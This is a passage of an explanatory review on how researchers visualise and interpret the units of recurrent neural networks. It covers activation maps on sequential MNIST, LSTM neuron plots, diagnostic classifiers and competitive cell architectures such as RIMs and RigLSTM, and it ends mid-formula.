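# Visual evidence for specialisation in the units of recurrent neural networks

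## What are the units of a recurrent network, and what would it mean for one to specialise?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks for speech recognition, machine translation, handwriting and language modelling. A trained network comes with no description of how it works, so researchers often plot when each part of the hidden state is active. If different parts are active on different kinds of input, the plot can suggest that they have divided the work between them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *RigLSTM*, drew that conclusion about a network that classified handwritten digits pixel by pixel, in which one part of the state seemed to handle the pen strokes and another the background. How well a plot supports this conclusion depends on what a "part"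 is and what it must do to count as specialised.

### The recurrent update

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a recurrent network as any network whose connections contain a cycle, so that some value in it depends on its own earlier value. At step $t$ the network receives an input $x_t$ and combines it with the hidden state left over from the step before:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

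In the simplest networks of this type, the function $f$ has the form $h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$. The matrix $W$ holds the weights on the current input, the matrix $U$ holds the weights on the previous hidden state, and $g$ is a fixed curve, often one that squashes each result into a limited range. A further matrix, $V$, turns the hidden state into an output, for example a probability for each of the ten digits. Training adjusts the three matrices, which then stay fixed. The same three apply at every step, so if part of the state behaves differently at step 10 and at step 500, the cause is a different input or a different previous state.

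A small invented network shows what the hidden state adds. Its state is a single number, it has no squashing curve, and its update is $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, starting from zero. The inputs 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 produce the states 0, 1, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The state stays above zero for the last two steps even though the inputs are zero. Activity at a given step therefore reflects recent history as well as the current input, and in principle it reflects every input since the start. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) describes each output as a function of all the inputs up to that point.

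Plain networks of this kind are hard to train on long sequences, because the error signal that training sends back through the steps tends to shrink to nothing or blow up. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced the design that most later work adopted, the LSTM. It keeps a second vector, the memory, beside the ordinary hidden vector, and controls the memory with gates. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current input and the previous hidden vector. In the now standard version, which includes a forget gate that the original design lacked, the update runs as follows:

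- The forget gate multiplies the old memory. Near 1 it keeps the stored value, and near 0 it wipes it.
- The input gate decides how much of a newly computed candidate value to add.
- The output gate decides how much of the resulting memory to show in the hidden vector.

When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, a memory value stays the same, for hundreds of steps if necessary. An LSTM carries both the memory vector and the hidden vector forward, so both belong to its hidden state in the broad sense. Their plots can look quite different, because a value held in memory doesn't appear in the hidden vector while its output gate is closed.

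### Neurons and cells

The literature uses "cell" for two objects of very different size. Karpathy and colleagues use it for one number in an LSTM's memory vector, while Wang and colleagues use it for a whole small LSTM with its own weights and vectors. Their digit network has six of these small LSTMs, each with a 100-dimensional state, and they compare it with an ordinary LSTM whose single hidden vector has 600 dimensions.

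It helps to distinguish three terms. A *neuron* is a single number in the network's state. A *cell* is a group of neurons that the network updates together, with its own weights and state vector. A *unit* is any part of the state that a researcher tracks separately, whether a neuron or a cell.

The difference in size matters when someone calls a unit "active". A neuron has one value at each step, which a plot can show. A cell has a hundred, so someone has to choose a rule for reducing them to one. In the network of Wang and colleagues, a cell counts as active at a step if the network updates it at that step. An inactive cell keeps its vectors unchanged, and other cells can still take them as input. An active cell could be doing several things at once, since it contains a hundred neurons.

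### A digit as a sequence of pixels

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Researchers turned it into a test of memory by feeding each image to a recurrent network one pixel at a time, a task now known as sequential MNIST. In *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (Le, Jaitly and Hinton, 2015), the network receives 784 pixels row by row, left to right from the top, and has to name the digit after the last one. Wang and colleagues converted every pixel to 0 or 1 and resized the images to sizes including 24 by 24, which gives 576 time steps.

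Because the network reads the image in scan order, each time step corresponds to one pixel. The pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ arrives at step $24(r-1)+c$, so step 300 is row 13, column 12. Writing a unit's activity at each of the 576 steps into the matching square of an empty grid produces an activation map, an image the same size as the digit. If a unit is active on the strokes, the digit is visible in its map.

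A viewer sees the finished map all at once, but the network receives the image one pixel at a time, so two properties of the map are easy to forget. First, neighbours along a row are one step apart, but neighbours in a column are 24 steps apart. An upright stroke three pixels wide, as in the digit 1, reaches the network as three 1s, then twenty-one 0s, then three 1s again, and so on down the image. Second, the network fills in the map from the top. At step 300 it has received twelve and a half rows, so the lower part of the digit cannot yet have affected the unit.

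Le and colleagues also trained networks on a harder version of the task, in which the pixels of every image are shuffled into the same random order. Each step still corresponds to one position in the image, so a map can still be made by undoing the shuffle, but neighbouring pixels may be hundreds of steps apart.

### Four claims about a stroke unit

Authors make at least four different claims about a unit that is active on most stroke pixels and few background pixels, and they often switch from one to another without saying so.

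The weakest claim is that the unit is *selective*, meaning that it responds differently to two kinds of input. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the pixels belong to strokes, and that the unit is active on 80% of those and 10% of the background pixels. Its selectivity is the difference between those two rates, which the activation map shows directly.

A different statement is that the unit *carries information* about strokes. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, take this to mean that the unit's state correlates with, or depends statistically on, the feature in question. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, turn it into a number that they call sensitivity:

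$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the feature (stroke or background), $r$ is the unit's response, $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the feature before the response is known, and $I(s;r)$ is how much knowing the response reduces that uncertainty. The result runs from 0 to 1. For the invented unit it is about 0.38, so knowing whether the unit is active removes a little over a third of the uncertainty about whether the pixel belongs to a stroke. That is less than the 80-to-10 contrast might suggest, mainly because the background is four times as large as the strokes, so even with a 10% response to background, a third of the unit's active steps fall there.

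A unit that is selective in this way always carries some information, but a unit can also carry information without being selective. A cell that the network updates at every step has a plain white map, which shows no selectivity, yet its hundred numbers may still contain a full record of the strokes. Carrying some information is also easy. On the most permissive conception of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, any function of the data that is not constant represents the data. In sequential MNIST with binary pixels, the current input is what determines whether "this is a stroke pixel" is true, so almost any neuron with a weight on the input will carry some information about it.

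To say that the unit *performs a function* is a much stronger claim, because it means that the network uses the information the unit carries. A neuron whose only input is the current pixel would have a perfect stroke map. Setting all its outgoing weights to zero, both those to other neurons and those to the output, would leave the map unchanged, because only the image affects the neuron, but the neuron would then contribute nothing to naming the digit. Baker and colleagues make the more general point that a state can hold information that matters for the goal, in a format that is easy to read out, and still go unused. In work on language models, Harding's 2023 paper *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), has one criterion for bearing information about a property and a separate one for the system's using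 that information in a task.

Whether a system uses a unit's response is a causal question. Pohl and colleagues conclude that the strongest evidence of use comes from changing the response directly while leaving the stimulus and the task alone. Their standard example is a 1990 experiment in which Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons in a motion area of the monkey brain. The stimulation pushed the monkeys' reports of what they saw towards the neurons' preferred direction of motion. Correlations had already linked such neurons to motion, and the experiment showed that the monkeys' decisions depended on them.

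The network names the digit only at the end, so the stroke unit's activity on a stroke in row 5 can affect the answer only if some trace of it survives to step 576, in that unit or in others that picked it up. Even a unit that the network uses may not have *specialised*. Functional specialisation requires a unit to do a part of the task that other units do not. If five of six cells track the strokes equally well, none of them has specialised in strokes, even if each has a good map.

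The last of the four statements, that the *network is modular*, is about the whole network, so evidence about a single unit cannot establish it. It also has two meanings. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish structural modularity, where connections are much denser within groups of units than between them, from functional modularity, where the groups perform specialised and distinct functions. They trained small recurrent networks to test whether the first produces the second. Six cells with separate weights have some structural separation by design, but that alone does not show whether they perform different functions.

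The weaker statements are still useful. Baker and colleagues say explicitly that the permissive notion of representation suits some research projects better than the strict ones. The problem is presenting evidence for one statement in the wording of another. They note that this happens in neuroscience, where a study shows that a response correlates with a stimulus and readers take it to imply that other brain areas use the information.

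### What a module would have to satisfy

The idea of a functional module comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) described mental systems such as vision and language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor listed nine features and counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. Several, such as innateness, make little sense for a trained network. Béna and Goodman draw four conditions from Fodor and a later refinement by Shallice and Cooper.

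A module should carry out *only a sub-function* of the overall task. The stroke unit would have to contribute something about strokes and leave a larger system to identify the digit. This condition is hard to apply to binary digit images because the background is everything except the strokes. Either one is therefore enough to identify the digit, and it is not obvious that "strokes" and "background" are two sub-tasks.

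*Separate modifiability* means that impairing one module should not affect how another works. The phrase is not on Fodor's list, but the idea is close to his point about characteristic breakdowns. Sternberg (1999), writing about mental processes, gives the clearest version of the test, which is to find one factor that changes part A but not part B, and another that changes B but not A. With digits, the experimenter cannot easily do this through the input, because adding a pixel to a stroke removes one from the background. The experimenter has to make the change inside the network instead, for instance by silencing the stroke unit and checking whether a supposed background unit still functions.

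*Information encapsulation* means that a module has restricted access to information outside its own state. Fodor's example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to people who have just measured them, because what they know does not reach the visual system. A stroke unit would be encapsulated if it used the pixels, its own memory and little else. Encapsulation depends on both the connections between units and the information that passes through them. In the network of Wang and colleagues, each active cell receives the hidden states of other cells by design, so encapsulation would have to be shown.

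The remaining condition is *domain specificity*, which requires that a module respond to and operate on only specific types of input. It is the only condition for which an activation map gives direct evidence, and Béna and Goodman likewise match recordings of activity to domain specificity and lesions to separate modifiability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two readings of the term: the range of inputs that turn a system on, and, in Fodor's own wording, the range of questions to which it provides answers. A map of the stroke unit addresses only the first reading, because it shows which pixels turn the unit on but not what the unit then computes. A unit that activates at every stroke pixel could be measuring stroke width, counting rows or tracking the digit's likely identity.

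## How can one see what a single unit responds to over time?

Each unit in an ordinary recurrent network holds some number at every step rather than being switched on or off, so anyone plotting its activity has to choose which number to plot and against what. Researchers developed most of the methods for this between 2007 and 2019, largely on LSTMs that read text. Figures in papers from 2026 still follow the same basic designs.

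### Colouring the input by a unit's value

The simplest method is to print the input and colour each item by the value of one neuron at that point. Karpathy and colleagues did this with LSTMs that predicted the next character in *War and Peace* or in the source code of the Linux kernel. They squashed the neuron's memory value at each character into the range from −1 to 1 and coloured the character on a scale from red to blue. The viewer then looks for a rule that would produce the colours.

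For several neurons the rule was easy to find. One started each line with a high value that declined with each character until the next line, in effect counting the line's length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the brackets after an "if" statement. Another rose as blocks of code became more deeply indented. The quote neuron worked over a passage of about 230 characters, even though training sent error signals back over only 100 steps at a time. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such neurons first develop on short passages and then keep working on longer ones.

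A coloured text can show that a neuron keeps track of a feature, but not how common such neurons are. Karpathy and colleagues report "multiple" readable neurons in networks with hundreds of neurons, but don't say how many they found or how they chose their examples. Later work suggests that the examples were unusual. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, found that single readable neurons were rare in networks trained on text or biological sequences, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. Such neurons were easier to find in a network trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, where one neuron could switch on at the start of a standard progression and stay on until it resolved. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that each word generally changed almost every neuron.

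The choice of passage matters too, because a neuron that looks like a quote detector in one paragraph may also respond to something that paragraph doesn't contain.

Karpathy and colleagues had some evidence for the line-length neuron beyond the picture. Line breaks in their copy of *War and Peace* came about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them much better than a model limited to the last 20 characters. The network must therefore keep some record of how far along the line it is, but it could be using a record in other neurons.

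Colouring an image instead of a text gives an activation map. Graves, Fernández and Schmidhuber (2013, first published in 2007) give an early example in *Multi-Dimensional Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their network moves through an image in two dimensions, so each pixel receives the hidden states of one neighbour in its row and one in its column. Four layers each start from a different corner, which gives every pixel access to the whole image. They showed one neuron from each layer on a frame of computer-generated video. Two of the four "masked off" parts of the image, which they describe as a common behaviour.

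These masks look like maps that would suggest a stroke unit, but the network was trained to assign every pixel to one of 155 textures, which directly rewarded it for finding the boundaries between regions. In the paper's version of the MNIST task, the network labelled every pixel with its digit or with "background", so the labels separated strokes from background. A network that only names the digit at the end gets no such labels, so a similar mask in its state would need another explanation.

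### Searching for the same pattern elsewhere

Strobelt and colleagues built the interactive tool LSTMVis partly to look beyond single examples. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds every neuron whose value stays at or above the threshold throughout the phrase. It can also drop neurons that were already on just before the phrase or stay on just after it. To show where else the network enters a similar state, rather than what one neuron does in one place, the tool then searches the dataset for other stretches of text in which many of the same neurons are on. It ranks these by the number of shared neurons, breaks ties in favour of those with fewer additional neurons on, and displays the top 50.

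The first test used an artificial language of brackets nested up to four levels deep. Selecting a stretch at the fourth level picked out several neurons, and the matches were other fourth-level stretches of various lengths. In a network trained to predict the next word of English text, selecting the phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, although the network had not been trained on grammar.

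The list of matches leaves out noun phrases in which the pattern does not occur. If the pattern occurred in only one noun phrase in ten, a large dataset could still fill all 50 places with noun phrases, and the user would not see the other 90%. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool cannot confirm or reject a hypothesis of this kind, so, as a separate check, they computed the set of active neurons for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled part of the text and plotted the results in two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase formed separate groups.

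The threshold also discards information. A neuron that marks a feature with a strongly negative value counts as off. A line-length counter would appear to be on for the first part of each line and off for the rest, which would hide the counting.

### Separating the present input from the stored state

All of these pictures plot a neuron's value, which depends on both the present input and the state left over from earlier steps. If a neuron is high on a stroke pixel, it may be responding to that pixel, or it may have already been high and stayed that way. The plot looks the same in both cases, so to distinguish them the researcher has to hold either the input or the earlier state fixed and vary the other.

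The table illustrates this with the small invented network from the previous section, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. It gives the network's new state for two stored states and two inputs.

| Stored state | New state if the input is 0 | New state if the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Going across a row changes only the input, which adds 1 in both rows. Going down a column changes only the stored state, which adds 0.75 in both columns. The two effects add because this network has no squashing curve or gates.

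The effects of individual characters are not additive for a neuron that tracks quotations. An ideal neuron of this kind would have the value 0 outside quotations and 1 inside them. Letters don't change this value. If the text uses the same mark to open and close quotations, the mark raises the value from 0 to 1 or lowers it from 1 to 0, so its effect depends entirely on the stored state.

In a trained digit network, the experimenter can vary the stored state, meaning the state of the whole network, since a neuron usually receives input from many others. One way is to choose two images with different top halves and the same bottom half. If a neuron has different values at the same step in row 13, the stored state must be the cause, because the inputs have been identical since the start of that row. To vary the present input instead, the experimenter can run the same image twice and flip only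 the pixel at step 300 in one of the runs. The experimenter can also write arbitrary numbers into the state, but they may put the network in a condition that no real image would produce.

Ming and colleagues approached the problem by averaging. They measured how much a neuron changed when a word arrived, then took the mean over every occurrence of that word in the data:

$$\hat{s}(x) = \frac{1}{N_x} \sum_{t:\,x_t = x} (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

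Here $N_x$ is the number of times the word $x$ occurs. They call the result the expected response. It shows which inputs raise or lower the neuron's value on average, over all the stored states that came before them.

The invented network shows how this differs from plotting the value. With the inputs 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, its state is 0, 1, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375. The two 1s change the state by 1 and 0.5, so the expected response to a 1 is their average, 0.75. The three 0s change it by 0, −0.75 and −0.375, so the expected response to a 0 is −0.375. A plot of the value shows positive numbers at the last two steps, where the input is 0, although the expected response to a 0 is negative.

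Ming and colleagues plotted these responses for an LSTM with 600 memory neurons per layer. The words "he" and "she" produced similar profiles across the neurons, while "for" produced a very different one. They also listed the words that each neuron responded to most strongly. In a smaller LSTM, two neurons both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs, so the same sign can mean different things in different neurons.

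Averaging a neuron's response to each character can hide a function that is obvious in coloured text. An ideal quote neuron changes by +1 at an opening mark and by −1 at a closing mark, so the two changes cancel. Letters cause no change, so the expected response is zero for every character.

Ming and colleagues examined the effect of context by comparing two restaurant reviews that contained the same clauses in a different order. One praised the food and then, after the word "though", complained about the staff. The other complained about the staff first and then praised the food. In a network trained to judge whether reviews were positive, the group of neurons associated with negative words changed much more at "though" in the first review. The word was the same in both reviews, so the difference came from the stored state. The design is good, but one pair of reviews is very little evidence.

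The method requires a limited set of inputs that recur, such as words. Binary pixels meet this requirement and need only two averages per neuron, one for each pixel value. But those averages would not distinguish the first pixel of a stroke from the tenth.

In a network with gates, the gates can also indicate how long a neuron stores information. Karpathy and colleagues recorded the fraction of steps at which each gate was almost fully open (above 0.9) or almost fully closed (below 0.1). Some neurons had forget gates that were open almost all the time, but none had one that was consistently closed, which would have made its memory depend only on what had just arrived. These statistics cover the whole test set instead of one passage, but they don't show what a neuron stores.

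### Feeding in controlled signals

Real text and images change in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which change a unit is responding to. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) borrowed an engineering method for testing an unfamiliar system by feeding it a simple signal. They took single neurons out of a trained LSTM, each with its gates, input weights and connection to itself, and fed each one a step (a signal that jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there) and a sine wave.

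The step input showed how far each neuron's output moved and how long it took to settle. The sine wave showed the size and frequency of the response, and whether it rose and fell with the input or against it. The resulting plots rank the neurons by each measure, so a researcher can see how quickly, how strongly and in which direction a neuron reacts without guessing a feature in advance.

One of their networks had 64 neurons and read MNIST digits pixel by pixel. They sorted the neurons by settling time and plotted all 64 while the intact network read a 6. The neurons that had settled fast in isolation reacted to the digit almost immediately, and the slow ones reacted later, so settling time gave some indication of how neurons behaved in the intact network. In a digit network with 128 neurons, removing a neuron with a strong response tended to reduce accuracy more than removing one with a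 weak response. In a network that classified protein structure, it made little difference which neuron they removed.

The main weakness of the test is that it isolates each neuron, whereas most neurons in the real network depend on one another. In the 128-neuron digit network, the mean settling time was about 7 time steps, or a quarter of a 28-pixel row. The network must keep information for hundreds of time steps, so much of its long-range memory probably depends on connections that the test removes. The test signals also differ from real digits, because a step signal corresponds to a stroke that starts and never ends, whereas an upright stroke reaches the network as short pulses one row apart. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that simple signals cannot capture everything an LSTM can do.

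### Tracing a value back to earlier inputs

An activation map shows a unit's activity at the step where it occurs, which may be long after the inputs that caused it. Gradients relate a later value back to earlier inputs. The gradient of the value with respect to an input is the rate at which the value would change if that input changed slightly.

In the invented network, the gradient of the fifth state with respect to the fifth input is 1, and it halves with each step back, to 0.25 at step 3 and 0.125 at step 2. The inputs at those two steps were 1s, so they contributed 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to the final state of 0.375. An activation map would show this 0.375 at step 5, where the input was 0. Multiplying each gradient by its input divides it between steps 2 and 3, whose inputs produced it.

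Graves and colleagues made such a map for an MNIST digit by computing the gradient of one output at one pixel with respect to every input pixel, then plotting the sizes as an image. The output was sensitive to pixels across the whole image, especially the outline of the digit. Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, did the same for networks that guess which word a user is typing, colouring each earlier character by the size of its gradient. Two of the networks had almost the same accuracy, 52.0% for a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and 51.4% for an LSTM, but they used context differently. When the word "grammar" appeared a second time in a passage, the GRU could suggest it after one letter, while the LSTM needed at least four.

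Madsen accepts that colouring text by one neuron works well for identifying a specific feature. He objects to using such pictures as evidence about a network's memory in general, because the result depends entirely on which feature the chosen neuron captures. A gradient map that starts from the output avoids that choice, but it describes the whole network rather than a particular unit. One can instead compute the gradient of a single neuron's value, but Ming and colleagues decided against this because the gradients of intermediate states were very sensitive to the state before them.

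A large gradient also doesn't mean that the network makes good use of an input. In one of Madsen's examples, the LSTM's prediction was sensitive to words from almost the entire sentence, yet its suggestions were far from correct. He adds that each map holds only for its own example. Binary pixels are a further difficulty because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a binary pixel can only flip. If a neuron is near the limit of its squashing curve, its gradient may be close to zero even though flipping the pixel would change the neuron's output a lot. For a 24-by-24 digit, flipping each pixel in turn and rerunning the network is more direct, and takes 576 extra runs.

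### Reading a feature from many neurons at once

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, first used activity plots but found them inadequate. They trained GRUs to solve nested sums, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time. With only 15 neurons, the network was small enough to plot in full. The activity of two neurons changed sharply whenever the network should have switched from adding to subtracting. From the plots, both seemed to do the same job, but the connections to the output showed that one pushed the answer down and the other had hardly any direct influence on it.

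They argue that looking at neurons one by one misses features spread over several neurons and neurons that carry several features. Their alternative is the diagnostic classifier. The researcher chooses a quantity the network might be tracking, computes its correct value at every step, and trains a simple linear model to predict that value from the hidden state. If the predictions are accurate on new sequences, the hidden state contains the information, regardless of how many neurons it is spread over.

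Hupkes and colleagues used this to compare two ways of solving the sums: working out each bracket separately and combining the results later, or keeping a running total of the whole expression. After the 3 in the example above, a network using the first method should hold −1, the value of the inner bracket, and one using the second should hold 6. The researchers plotted the predicted values against the correct ones over time. On 5,000 sums with nine numbers each, the correlation was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the separate brackets. The predicted values also moved smoothly where the exact running total would jump or stay still, so the network was at best approximating that method.

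A state can carry information that the network never uses, so an accurate prediction is weaker evidence that the network computes the quantity than Hupkes and colleagues take it to be. The classifier also reads the whole state, so it doesn't identify a specialised unit. In a digit network, predicting whether the current pixel belongs to a stroke wouldn't test memory, since that pixel has only just entered the network. Predicting the pixel directly above it, which arrived 24 steps earlier, would be a better test, although neighbouring pixels are often the same and a classifier could do fairly well by guessing from the current one.

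### Pictures from newer recurrent networks

Most of these methods need only a vector that changes from step to step, so they also apply to state-space models, a newer family of sequence networks that carry a state forward. Other recent designs define a step or a unit differently.

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly to the whole input, so a step is one pass through those layers instead of one pixel or word. In *LoopVL*, Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) use an image and a question as the input. Each patch of the image keeps its place in the state, so they could plot which patches a given layer attends to in each pass, and they found pronounced shifts between passes. The maps describe whole layers, not single units, but because the image is the same in every pass, a shift mainly reflects the changed state.

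Qian and colleagues also intervened on the model. For the second half of the computation, they froze the part of the state that represents the image, and accuracy fell on all four benchmarks they tried. A version trained with this restriction from the start also did worse than the normal model. Updating the image state therefore helps the model answer, though the experiment doesn't show that the attention shifts are the reason.

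Neural cellular automata are even easier to picture. They repeatedly apply the same small set of weights at every position of a grid. Each position holds a list of numbers, called channels, so one channel across the whole grid forms an image. Each position receives information only from its immediate neighbours. *MetaLearnNCA* (Guichard and Nichele, 2026) combines two of these automata in a system that learns new characters from a few examples. The first automaton classifies images. The second receives the first one's errors on the labelled examples and writes 24 "program" channels, which then stay fixed while the first classifies new images.

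They trained the system on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and displayed its channels on MNIST because digits are easier to recognise. From the pictures, they assigned functions to four program channels: "spot attention" for channel 5, positive shape matching for channel 13, negative shape matching for channel 21, and more complex compound features for channel 23. An appendix shows all 46 program and working channels, so readers can judge how typical these four are.

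The pictures are not enough to justify the names. The system keeps errors only at stroke pixels, so the signals that shape the program start out in the form of the example digits. Some digit-like shapes in the program are therefore to be expected, whatever each channel does. "Matching" would mean that a channel's effect depends on how well a new image fits its shape, which a picture of a fixed channel can't show. Guichard and Nichele also ran the same trained network twice on MNIST, with different example digits and different random starting values. Accuracy was almost identical, at 91.92% and 91.93%, but the program channels differed by 0.20 on average and by up to 1.2 in places, so a name that fits a channel in one run may not fit it in the next.

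They also set each program channel to zero in turn, using Omniglot and a single random seed. Accuracy started at 97% and fell by at most 1.5 to 3 percentage points, so they called the channels redundant. Because the pictures came from a different dataset, this isn't a direct test of the four names, but it is evidence against the idea that each channel has its own indispensable function.

A month earlier, the same two researchers had drawn a rather different conclusion about another automaton. *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels* (2026) reports that the automaton's hidden channels minimise redundancy and settle into "mutually orthogonal" roles. Part of the evidence is the cosine similarity between channels, which is near zero when their maps have little overlap. But if one channel detected strokes in the left half of an image and another detected them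 in the right half, their similarity would also be near zero, even though they did the same job.

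## How does a network of competing cells choose which cells to update?

Two architectures switch whole cells on and off as part of their computation, so researchers don't have to choose what to plot. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) introduced the first, Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs). Wang and colleagues designed the second, RigLSTM, to improve on RIMs. Both give every cell a score at every step, update the k cells with the highest scores and leave the rest alone. This rule is called top-k selection. An activation map of such a network records which cells were in the top k at each step, so its meaning depends on what goes into the scores.

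### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

Goyal and colleagues observe that many physical processes run separately most of the time. Two balls on a table, for example, affect each other only when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network connects every neuron to every other, so to keep six such processes apart it would have to learn to set five-sixths of those connections to exactly zero. Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs) build in this separation by dividing the state into cells, each a small LSTM or GRU with its own weights. The digit network has six cells of 100 neurons each.

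The cells get their scores from attention, a method of looking things up by similarity. Each cell computes a vector from its state, its query, and compares it with a key computed from each item of input. The better the match, the more the cell receives of the value that goes with that key. For cell $j$, the result is

$$A_j = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{h_j W_j^q\,(XW^e)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) XW^v$$

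The matrix $W_j^q$ turns the cell's state $h_j$ into its query, $W^e$ produces the keys, $W^v$ produces the values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When the input is a single pixel, the two rows of $X$ are the pixel's vector and a row of zeros, the null input.

The null input gives each cell an alternative to the pixel. If the pixel were the only item, the softmax would assign it a weight of 1 for every cell, so the weights could not be used to rank the cells. The null input's key is also zero, so its match score is always 0. If the pixel's match score for cell $j$ is $a_j$, the cell's weight on the pixel is therefore $e^{a_j}/(1+e^{a_j})$, and the rest goes to the null input. A score of 2 puts 88% of the weight on the pixel, a score of 0 puts 50%, and a score of −1 puts 27%.

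The network updates the k cells that attend least to the null input. For a single pixel, these are the k cells with the highest $a_j$. The researcher sets k in advance. On a task that required copying a sequence after a long gap, Goyal and colleagues got the best results with 30% to 70% of the cells active. They observed that too few active cells tended to make training harder, while too many reduced the benefit on unfamiliar inputs.

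Because k is fixed, the network updates exactly k cells at every step, even if the input matches none of them well. If all six cells put most of their weight on the null input, the four highest-scoring cells still count as active. A cell can also switch off if another cell's score rises, even though its own stays the same. A white pixel in a cell's map means only that the cell was among the k highest-scoring.

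Each active cell then runs its own LSTM or GRU on the input it received, and the inactive cells keep their states exactly. Finally, the active cells read from all the cells, through a second round of attention:

$$h_j^{\text{new}} = \tilde{h}_j + \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\tilde{q}_j \tilde{K}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\tilde{V}$$

Here $\tilde{h}_j$ is the state after the cell's own update and $\tilde{q}_j$ is a new query computed from it. The keys $\tilde{K}$ and values $\tilde{V}$ come from the states of all the cells, including the inactive ones. Goyal and colleagues let active cells read from inactive ones because an inactive cell may hold context that becomes relevant later. They expected this to matter for digits, where a cell could store information about earlier pixels while inactive over an empty region. If so, the black stretches of its map would be periods when it was storing that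 information.

### Why competition might produce specialists

These formulas don't assign tasks to cells. The expectation that cells would specialise anyway comes from an earlier experiment. In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) altered MNIST digits in ten ways, by shifting them four pixels in one of eight directions, inverting the contrast or adding noise. A group of small networks, the experts, each attempted to restore every altered digit, and another network scored how closely each result resembled an unaltered digit. Only the highest-scoring expert learned from that image. An expert that was slightly better at removing noise would therefore score highest on more of the noisy digits, get more training on them and improve further.

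Even in this setting, one expert per task is not guaranteed. Parascandolo and colleagues point out that with too many experts, some may never win, or two may split one task. With too few, one expert may take on several.

Goyal and colleagues cite this work for the claim that competition tends to make the learned parts independent when independent physical mechanisms generated the data. The ten alterations meet that condition, since a shift is unrelated to added noise. Strokes and background do not obviously meet it, because no separate process draws the background. Goyal and colleagues nevertheless expected different sets of cells to be active on digit pixels and on empty ones. Goyal (2021), in a talk also titled *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, reported a cell that attended to the foreground of small colour photographs. Wang and colleagues were looking for a division that Goyal and colleagues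 had already predicted.

RIMs also differ from the original competition, in which Parascandolo and colleagues picked the winner by the quality of its output. RIMs choose cells by how well a query matches a key, before the cells have processed the input, so a high score is no evidence that a cell handles that input well. Training can make the score reflect how well the cell handles the input, because the attention weight also scales the input that an active cell receives. If a cell would do better with more or less of a certain input, training can adjust its query accordingly. But with four of six cells active, the winners learn together, and each can come to depend on the other three.

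Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, studied this last problem in a non-recurrent image classifier. They divided the neurons of a layer into groups and let the most strongly active group handle each image. Images from related classes went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, although the rule for choosing groups did not use class labels. In a comparison network, all the groups stayed active during training. The strongest group still varied with the class of the image, but the groups had adapted to one another and did not work well alone, so this pattern does not show that groups can work independently.

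The feedback that produces specialists can also let one group take over. Rossigneux and Haroun explain that a group that responds slightly more strongly at the start receives more images, so it gets more training and responds more strongly still, and it may eventually handle every image. They prevent this with a term in the training objective that rewards even use of the groups. Neither Goyal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe such a term for their networks. One cell cannot take over completely when the rule always updates four or five cells out of six, but a cell could still lose at almost every step and contribute little beyond what it stored early on.

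### What RigLSTM changes

Wang and colleagues had three objections to RIMs. The first is that every active cell receives the same pixel vector, only scaled by a different weight, because the null input contributes a value of zero. They thought cells would specialise better if they received different information. RigLSTM therefore drops the null input and passes the pixel vector through K different linear maps to produce K "views" of it. Each cell takes the views that best match its state.

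The second objection is that a RIM cell reads from the other cells after its own update. If it was inactive at the previous step, it has read nothing recently, so its next update uses outdated information about the rest of the network. RigLSTM instead includes the other cells' states in the input to the update.

The third objection is that a RIM carries a cell's old state forward by adding it in, regardless of the current input. RigLSTM instead uses a weighted average whose weights depend on the input and the other cells.

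A step of RigLSTM begins with a similarity score between each view and each cell, the inner product of the two vectors:

$$s_{kj} = x_k \cdot h_j$$

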